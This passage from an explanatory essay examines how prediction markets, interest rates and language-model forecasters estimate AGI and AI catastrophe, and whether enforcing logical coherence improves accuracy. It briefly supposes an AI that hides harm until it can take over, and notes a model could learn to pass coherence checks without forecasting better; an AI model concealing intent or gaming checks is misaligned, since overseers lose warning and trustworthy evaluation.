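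This result depends on several assumptions. The trader must place no value on money after the catastrophe, including money for heirs or for rebuilding. The exchange must allow the uncovered position, and waiting must cost nothing. If the exchange demands a full deposit and pays no interest, the trader puts up $0.90 to get $1 in 2035, a return of 1.2% a year when 4% is available elsewhere. The same trader wouldn't buy NO on the catastrophe unless YES cost more than about 30 cents, and wouldn't buy YES at any price. The YES price is pulled toward zero because traders can't use the payout after the catastrophe, but lock-up discourages the people who would push it there. Paying interest makes prices more coherent for ordinary events, but for extinction it could make the downward bias worse.

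*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) derives a more general version of this point. It shows that when two assets pay at the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on outcomes in which money still has value. Dividing the price of a contract on human extinction by the price of a bond with the same date therefore can't reveal the chance of extinction. The contract pays only when money is worthless, so its price should be zero whether that chance is 1% or 50%.

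### Catastrophes that people survive

The bias can reverse if the catastrophe leaves survivors and a working exchange. Suppose all traders agree that there is a 50% chance of AGI and, if AGI happens, a 20% chance of catastrophe. The table ignores delay and assumes that a dollar is worth the same in the two outcomes without a catastrophe.

| Value of a dollar after the catastrophe, compared with other outcomes | AGI | Catastrophe given AGI | Catastrophe |
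|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.4¢ | 0¢ | 0¢ |
| Half as much | 47.4¢ | 11.1¢ | 5.3¢ |
| The same | 50.0¢ | 20.0¢ | 10.0¢ |
| Twice as much | 54.5¢ | 33.3¢ | 18.2¢ |

Each row satisfies the product rule, so a coherence check would not detect the bias. The AGI price is also biased, because the payout is worthless in some of the outcomes where AGI arrives. The traders agree that AGI has a 50% chance, so a reader who takes the price of 44.4 cents as the market's estimate would be nearly six points too low.

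A dollar could easily be worth more after a survivable disaster, since people would be poorer, so a contract that pays out then would act as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models AI stocks as this kind of insurance. In its example, a sudden advance in AI raises total output by half but cuts the typical household's consumption by 25%. Given the risk aversion Chen assumes, an extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as it was before. At that ratio, a contract that pays $1 if the event happens would trade at about 26 cents when the event has a 10% chance. The possibility of extinction reduces the extra value of AI stocks, because no insurance pays after extinction.

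The exchange also has to survive to pay traders. If there is only a one-in-three chance that it pays after the disaster, that cancels the threefold increase in the dollar's value. The price of a contract on "AI catastrophe" can therefore be biased up or down, depending on whether its rules define catastrophe as 10,000 deaths, a collapse of government or human extinction.

Forecasting sites that pay in points have a similar bias. Suppose a forecaster on Metaculus thinks human extinction has a 10% chance. If humanity survives, a forecast of 1% scores better than an honest 10%, and if it doesn't, no one is left to be scored. A forecaster who cares only about points therefore does best by forecasting as close to zero as the site permits. The bias may be weaker than in a real-money market, because points are worth little and many forecasters probably want to be honest. But there is no record of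 past human extinctions to check a low forecast against, so nobody can measure how much of it comes from the scoring.

### Bets paid in advance

One proposed solution is for the optimist to pay first. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could kill everyone, and published the terms (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, which Yudkowsky can spend before any catastrophe. If AI outside human control hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

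The terms are much weaker evidence of the two men's beliefs than they seem. Doubling money in 13 years is a return of 5.5% a year after inflation. The economist Scott Sumner pointed out in a comment that the bet is hard to distinguish from a loan, since nobody would repay an ordinary loan after the end of the world either. However likely either man thought doom was, an ordinary loan would be the better deal for Yudkowsky if he could borrow at less than 5.5% after inflation, and the bet would be the better investment for Caplan if his other investments earned less than that, since the end of the world would wipe them out too. Caplan describes it as mainly a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates will stay below 5.5%. Yudkowsky added that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong view, and that he had partly been joking about exploiting Caplan's habit of winning bets.

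*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet with more extreme terms, in which Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date. This is a return of at least 19% a year. Someone who values a dollar in 2030 as much as one today should accept only if they put the chance of doom above 50%. But if Colburn could have borrowed at a lower rate, he more likely accepted for the publicity than for the money.

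Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily, and says he has never met one who claimed to do so. This is a fair challenge to anyone nearly certain of doom. But someone who puts the chance at 20% still has, by their own estimate, an 80% chance of having to repay the debt, and may have nothing urgent to spend the money on.

Prepaid bets also don't transfer well to an exchange. The optimist has to trust the pessimist to repay money years after the pessimist has spent it. An exchange would normally remove that risk by requiring a deposit, but then the pessimist couldn't spend the money before the catastrophe, which was the reason for paying in advance. Private bets are likely to stay small, and they produce no public price that an arbitrageur could compare with other forecasts.

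### Selling early and betting on warnings

A trader can also profit from a catastrophe contract without a payout, by buying it at 5 cents and selling it at 10 if people become more worried. But the last holder of an extinction contract gets nothing of value, so a high price depends on each buyer expecting to find another one. Resale works better for survivable disasters, where the last holder may still be able to spend the payout.

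Contracts on earlier warning events pay out while winners can still spend the money. For example, an exchange could list a contract on whether an AI system will cause 1,000 deaths by 2030. However, the price gives only the chance of the warning event, so someone still has to estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without it. Suppose the contract trades at 20 cents, implying a 20% chance of a warning. If catastrophe has a 30% chance after a warning and a 5% chance without one, its overall chance is 10%. If those two figures are 10% and 2%, the overall chance is 3.6%.

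The relation between the warning and extinction could also change once the warning arrives. A serious accident might show that AI is more dangerous than people thought, or it might frighten governments into controlling AI. The price of the warning contract could therefore rise while the chance of extinction falls. If an AI system did no visible harm until it could take over, there would be no warning to bet on.

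### Interest rates as a forecast of AGI

Bonds are also promises that would be worthless after extinction, and the bond market is much larger. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a January 2023 forum post that real interest rates would be high if investors expected AGI soon. Their academic version, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), bases the argument on standard asset-pricing theory.

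People have less reason to save today if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, or if they expect to be dead. Lenders then become scarcer, so borrowers have to offer a higher interest rate. In the simplest textbook version, the real rate is the sum of people's impatience, the yearly chance of extinction, and expected growth multiplied by a number for how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If impatience is 1%, that number is 1, and there is no extinction risk, then growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction adds five percentage points.

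Trading on interest rates avoids some of the problems with catastrophe contracts. A pessimist can borrow and spend now instead of waiting for a useless payout, and expecting either a good or a bad outcome pushes rates in the same direction. Since rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low in early 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) used interest rates and asset prices as evidence that it was a long way off.

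Rates have risen since then. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate in March 2026 at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. He attributes much of the increase since the pandemic to monetary policy, though he thinks borrowing for data centres probably contributes too. He thinks the rate shows that investors don't confidently expect growth of around 30% a year within the next few decades, but that it can't show whether they expect 5% or only 2 or 3%.

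Moderate probabilities are also hard to infer from interest rates. If there is a 20% chance that money will be worthless in 30 years, because everyone is dead or everything is free, the 30-year rate needs to rise by only about 0.75 percentage points. A 50% chance adds about 2.4 points. A rate of 2.75% could therefore imply a 20% chance of such an outcome to someone who thinks the rate would be 2% without AI, a 50% chance to someone who thinks it would be 0.4%, and no chance to someone who thinks it would be 2.75% anyway.

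Economists don't know what the rate would be without AI nearly well enough to choose between these readings. The neutral real rate is the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. Haver Analytics reports that its estimated average across eleven advanced economies was about minus a third of a percent after the financial crisis. It has since recovered to about 1.2%. This change shows how far ordinary estimates can move, although the neutral rate isn't a 30-year rate.

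### Whether AI progress raises or lowers rates

The direction of the effect is also in dispute. Marginal Revolution's early reply, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objected that economic growth isn't a single thing, so its effect on rates is less clear than the argument assumes. Maresca has since built models with opposite results. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people save to compete for a larger share of future AI labour, and one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without that competition. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a later model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero.

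The later result is possible because the gains from AI may not go to the people who buy bonds. If AI makes shareholders rich and workers poor, people who fear losing their wages may save more and so accept a lower interest rate, even though the economy as a whole is growing faster.

Andrews and Farboodi studied American bond yields around 30 major AI releases between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases when Metaculus's forecast date for general AI moved earlier. Around the other 13, when the date moved later, yields did not change significantly. The results hold under several checks for other news, though they are weaker over longer windows.

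In the textbook model, falling yields around good AI news mean that investors expect slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. To explain the average fall, each AI release would have to lower expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of extinction or extreme abundance by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, the totals would be 1.5 and 2.9 points, which seems far too much. A change in the chance that money becomes worthless also can't be the whole explanation, because it would affect ordinary and inflation-protected bonds equally, but the ratio of their prices changed at long maturities.

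Andrews and Farboodi consider other explanations. AI gains may go to wealthy people who save most of them, or faster growth may make government debt safer. The second looks less likely, because the price of insurance against an American default showed no strong pattern around the releases. They can't tell from their data which of the remaining explanations is right.

The result also depends on which releases are included. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reproduces the fall in yields around closed-model releases, but finds that yields rose by roughly a tenth of a point around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download. When both kinds are included, the cumulative effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

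### Why the gap with forecasts stays open

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) gives Metaculus's median date for transformative AI as 2032, as of April 2026. Halperin had said only weeks earlier that bond markets weren't pricing in an economic explosion soon. These forecasts can both be right, because Metaculus asks when an AI system will pass certain tests, and a system could pass them all in 2032 without raising growth to 30% a year.

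Even if bonds and the prediction market concerned the same event, the gap between them would offer no arbitrage. Suppose a trader thinks bond prices imply a lower chance of AGI than a prediction market does. The trader buys NO on AGI and bets that bond yields will rise. If AGI doesn't arrive, the NO pays. If it arrives and yields rise, the bond position pays. But if AGI arrives and yields fall, as in Maresca's later model, the trader loses on both positions. Even if AGI doesn't arrive, yields could fall for unrelated reasons, and the trader could lose more on bonds than the NO pays.

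The trader is therefore betting on a theory of how AGI affects interest rates. If yields later rose to match the forecasts, investors might have changed their minds about AGI, or governments might have borrowed more. If Metaculus's date moved later instead, its forecasters might have learned from the bond market, or an AI system might have failed to assemble a model car.

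## Whether restoring coherence makes forecasts more accurate

Closing a gap between linked forecasts makes them consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. For any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better, but it doesn't follow that more coherent forecasters are usually more accurate, or that making a forecaster coherent will improve its forecasts. The best evidence on both questions comes from AI forecasters, because researchers can ask a language model thousands of linked questions and test how correcting the answers affects accuracy.

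### The improvement that is guaranteed

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. De Finetti showed that for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set has a better Brier score whatever the outcome. Joel Predd and colleagues extended this in 2009 to a wide class of other scoring rules.

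Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 60% chance by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. The table shows the Brier score for those forecasts and for four ways to correct them.

| Forecasts for 2030 and 2035 | AGI by 2030 | AGI from 2031 to 2035 | No AGI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 50% | 0.2050 | 0.3050 | 0.3050 |
| 55% and 55% | 0.2025 | 0.2525 | 0.3025 |
| 51% and 59% | 0.2041 | 0.2141 | 0.3041 |
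| 60% and 60% | 0.1600 | 0.2600 | 0.3600 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

Changing both forecasts to 55% improves the score whatever happens, but so does changing the 2030 forecast to 51% and the 2035 forecast to 59%, so the theorem doesn't single out one correction. It also doesn't guarantee an improvement when only one forecast changes. Raising the 2035 forecast to 60% makes the score worse if AGI hasn't arrived by then, and lowering the 2030 forecast to 50% makes it worse if AGI arrives by 2030. But if the 60% came from careful research and the 50% was a guess, raising the 2035 forecast is the sensible correction. The theorem doesn't account for this because it uses only the probabilities, not how they were produced.

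### Whether coherent forecasters are more accurate

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten logical checks. They treated a model's forecasts as the prices of a logarithmic market maker with b = $1, and calculated the largest profit an arbitrageur could guarantee. If p is the forecast for an event and q is the forecast that it won't happen, the profit is

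V = −2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, this profit is about one cent, and Paleka and colleagues counted any violation at least that large as a failed check. The sum of 0.89 and 0.01 is also ten percentage points away from 1, but those forecasts allow a profit of nearly six cents. The measure is stricter near 0 and 1, which is useful for forecasts of AI catastrophe, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a lot.

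The questions came from Metaculus, Manifold and news articles, and all resolved between May and August 2024. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and o1-mini. A positive correlation in the table means models with larger violations had worse Brier scores.

| Check | Rule | Correlation, Metaculus and Manifold | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | A and "not A" sum to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
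| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, A is no more likely than B | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "A and B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "A or B" is within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | "A or B" equals A plus "B but not A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
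| Conditional | A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | A equals the weighted average of "A given B" and "A given not B" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional checks, which test the product rule linking AGI, catastrophe, and catastrophe given AGI, predicted accuracy best. It is encouraging that models that obeyed this rule also forecast well. Several of the other checks barely predicted accuracy. A second measure, which compares each violation with the random variation expected in a forecaster's answers, gave higher overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

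However, these correlations come from just over a dozen forecasters, many of them versions of the same model. A more capable model may be better at both logic and forecasting. The models' error rates on a general knowledge test also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 on the Metaculus and Manifold questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The overall arbitrage measure correlated only slightly more strongly with Brier scores than those error rates did, although the conditional check correlated much more strongly.

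Those models are old, but newer ones show a similar pattern. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the chances that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a separate session and calculated the largest profit an arbitrageur could guarantee per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, instead of their sum, 78.33%. An arbitrageur who staked a third of a dollar on each of the three would be certain to make about 1.1 cents.

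The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the stock returns in training, which would affect their accuracy scores. GPT-OSS-120B had not, because it came out before the test period.

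Andrews and Sarkar also found that incoherence rose when questions linked two stocks or several days. Adding a relevant news headline increased it further, and irrelevant details could increase it tenfold. By contrast, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models did very well on two consistency measures. Its checks compared the outcomes of a single event, which may be easier to keep consistent than answers from separate sessions. Forecasts about AGI, unemployment and catastrophe are more like the linked questions on which the models did badly.

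### Correcting forecasts without new information

Paleka and colleagues tested directly whether correcting incoherent forecasts makes them more accurate, which a correlation between coherence and accuracy doesn't show. For each question, their program, ArbitrageForecaster, writes a logically related question, asks the same model for both forecasts, and replaces them with the prices that would remain after an arbitrageur traded on them. If a model gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance and "no AGI by 2035" a 40% chance, the program changes these to about 44% and 56%. Arbitrage between two equally deep logarithmic markets on AGI by 2035, one starting at 30% and the other at 60%, would also bring both to about 44%.

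They applied this to GPT-4o-mini, repeating the correction up to four times. The table shows the results for news questions after four rounds.

| Check used for the correction | Average violation of that check | Average violation of all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
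| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction greatly reduced violations of the check it targeted, but Paleka and colleagues found no reliable improvement in accuracy or on the other checks. Correcting for negation made the forecasts less accurate and roughly doubled violations of the conditional rule. The other two corrections helped a little. The expected-evidence check had been one of the worst predictors of accuracy when Paleka and colleagues compared models, but correcting for it produced the best Brier score.

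The failure with negation is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem guarantees a better combined score on the question and its negation, and Paleka and colleagues scored only the original question. For example, a model might give 30% to AGI by 2035 and 40% to no AGI by then, which the correction changes to 44% and 56%. If 30% was right, the first forecast gets worse, but the second improves by more, so the combined score is better. GPT-4o-mini may have been worse at negated questions, in which case the correction would have spread errors from those answers to the original forecasts.

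A developer could instead train a model to be coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes a training penalty that grows with the size of the coherence violation, and reviews earlier work in which training made models more coherent. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to pass coherence checks without forecasting better. A model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is also perfectly coherent.

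### Correcting forecasts with the reasons behind them

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, got better results by looking at why the forecasts differed. For each question, a model wrote related questions: the negation, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain in which each event implies the next. A different model, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, which could search the web, answered every question separately and explained its answers. Yuan and colleagues then trained a small model to read all the forecasts and explanations together and revise the numbers.

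The uncorrected forecasts were very inconsistent. The forecasts for an event and its negation should add up to 100%, but their sum was off by about 22 percentage points (a root-mean-square average, which gives more weight to large errors). After the revision, it was off by about seven points.

Yuan and colleagues compared their method with several simpler ones on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction platforms and public data such as stock prices. The questions came out between May and July 2026, after both models were released.

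| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sums to 100% | Change in violations of implication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the explanations | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last two methods both removed every violation, but one improved accuracy slightly and the other reduced it. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question removed only about half of the inconsistency but produced 70% of the trained model's gain in accuracy. Some of the inconsistency was evidently random variation between answers, which averaging removes without logical rules.

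When Yuan and colleagues removed the explanations, the trained model's improvement fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as the improvement from moving to the nearest consistent forecasts. The explanations therefore seem to account for most of the benefit, though this comparison doesn't show how much came from reading about the linked questions rather than rereading the evidence on the original one. The correction also reduced the Brier score on negated questions by 20%, twice as much as on the originals. This suggests that GPT-5.1's negated forecasts were less accurate to begin with, which would fit the explanation for ArbitrageForecaster's failure.

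Yuan and colleagues give an example in which the probabilities alone are not enough to determine which forecast to change. A model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. Moving both to 45% improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%. But if the true chances are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right, and moving it to 45% makes it worse. If the explanation for the second forecast relied on an old poll, someone who read that explanation would know to lower the second forecast.

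The same approach could work for the earlier violation, where the forecasts were 50% for AGI, 20% for catastrophe given AGI, and 5% for catastrophe. The 5% might come from a forecaster who hadn't considered the latest safety tests. Market prices come without explanations, so an arbitrageur would have to research all three questions to find such an oversight. But the evidence for this approach comes from questions that resolved within months, and forecasts about AGI in 2035 may rest on arguments that are much harder to check.

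### How good AI forecasters are now

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting competitions. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in Metaculus's summer contest by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant. The professionals had led by 20 points a year earlier.

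The ForecastBench comparison uses predictions that superforecasters made in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with current AI, a weakness it acknowledges. Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, adds in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters in the comparison worked mostly alone, whereas superforecasters do better in teams.

Good Judgment also asks whether the AI systems are making their own forecasts. ForecastBench gives them the current price for questions from prediction markets, and GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, looked at every entrant with enough resolved market questions and found that, after allowing for the number of tests, neither the entrants nor the superforecasters had reliably beaten the price.

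Using the market price is sensible if the aim is accuracy. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe a system from the company Cassi that compares its forecast with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a language model reviews the forecast and may change it. This step improved the system's Brier score by almost 0.01. But the estimate may move simply because the system's designers told it to consult the price, so later agreement between the two is weak evidence that the price was right. If a market priced AGI by an earlier deadline as more likely than AGI by a later one, a system that copied both prices would also copy the inconsistency.

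*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The experts Alexander interviewed thought the systems had improved since then but were still worse than top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test, so these findings may soon be out of date.

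The weakness matters for AI risk because the probability of catastrophe given AGI is a conditional forecast. An AI system could supply the probabilities for a joint market like Hanson's, which would automatically make the market's forecasts coherent. But if the system misjudged how AGI affects the chance of catastrophe, the forecasts would consistently repeat that mistake.

Policymakers often want to know about causes too, which a conditional forecast may not reveal. Catastrophe might be more likely when governments sign an AI treaty, but only because they would sign one after seeing signs of danger. The institute is studying whether AI can distinguish causation from correlation by having it forecast the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and observe what follows, which they can't do with a treaty.

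### What AI traders might do to linked prices

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reports that a startup founder claimed to have turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months by trading with an AI forecaster. An AI can look for mispriced contracts and bet on hundreds of markets a week, which would take a person far too long. The founder didn't expect to repeat the result, because the AI had already taken most of the easy profits and similar systems had begun to compete with it.

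The account doesn't show how much of the money came from linked contracts. AI should make violations easier to find, and a $9 profit might be worth taking if the search costs a few cents. But the founder's system was probably already trading in the spring of 2026, when Gebele and colleagues still found many underpriced complete sets of YES contracts. If AI traders were closing such gaps, they had left many that tie up money until settlement.

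A trader who can forecast well also has better uses for the money than arbitrage. In the example with contracts on AGI, catastrophe, and catastrophe given AGI, a trader who knows which price is wrong can trade that contract alone. The table assumes that the exchange requires a full deposit and pays no interest, settlement is nine years away, and money is worth the same in every outcome.

| What the trader knows | Trade | Money tied up | Expected payout | Expected return per year |
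|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe should be at 10% | Buy YES on catastrophe | $0.05 | $0.10 | 8.0% |
| AGI should be at 25% | Buy NO on AGI | $0.50 | $0.75 | 4.6% |
| Catastrophe given AGI should be at 10% | Sell the conditional contract | $0.80 | $0.85 | 0.7% |
| Only that the prices conflict | Make all three trades | $0.95 | $1.00 | 0.6% |

If the trader can earn 4% a year elsewhere, only the first two trades are worthwhile. AI traders who forecast well would therefore correct the catastrophe price if it was too low, or the AGI price if it was too high. Either correction would make the market more accurate as well as more coherent. But if the conditional price was too high, they might not correct it, even though they knew the right figure. The single trades are also risky, unlike the arbitrage.

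### Errors that forecasters share

A set of forecasts can be coherent and still be wrong in the same direction. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, meaning one of seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

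No consistency check would have raised the 5% chance of a solution that year, because it is consistent with a 95% chance of no solution that year and with a 10% chance of one by the end of 2027 and 20% by 2030. The 5%, 10% and 20% could all have been too low, and an arbitrageur would still have found nothing to trade. Comparing different forecasters wouldn't have helped either, because people and AI systems agreed.

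One surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were wrong, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that many forecasts over 18 months underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, but AI experts did too. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. These errors aren't independent, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will probably be wrong about many questions at once. Some of the experts Alexander interviewed doubt that AI is unusually hard to forecast.

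When forecasts share an error, restoring coherence can make the most accurate one worse. Suppose a market prices AGI by 2030 at 60% and AGI by 2035 and by 2040 at 50% each, while the true chances are 60%, 70% and 75%. As in the earlier example with three deadlines, moving to the nearest coherent prices puts all three at 53.4%. This reduces the total squared error by about a quarter because the later prices improve, though they are still too low. But the 2030 price, which was right, is now more than six points too low, so anyone who uses only that price gets a worse forecast.

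### Coherence in the long run

No real forecaster can be fully coherent, because that requires knowing every logical consequence of what one already accepts. A mathematical statement that has a proof, for example, could never have turned out false, even before anyone found the proof. A fully coherent forecaster would therefore have given the Riemann hypothesis a 100% chance long before Alpöge's proof. Any lower price would have offered a sure profit to a trader who knew the answer.

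In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a more realistic standard called logical induction. They imagined a program that publishes prices for mathematical statements every day and traders who bet against it. The prices meet the standard if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

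The program can therefore publish incoherent prices on any given day, as long as no efficient strategy can profit from them without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that prices meeting this standard converge over time and are coherent in the limit. For example, if the program kept pricing a statement noticeably higher than another statement it implies, a trader could easily detect the error and profit from it repeatedly, so the gap must eventually shrink toward zero.

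They also found an algorithm that meets the standard, but it is far too slow to use. Each day it simulates a growing list of trading strategies with limited budgets and chooses prices at which their combined trades make almost no profit. Which price moves on a given day depends on the strategies in the simulation and their budgets. The standard sets no deadline for removing a violation and doesn't specify which price should change. If a statement costs 60 cents and a statement it implies costs 50, the algorithm may lower the first price, raise the second, or leave both alone that day.
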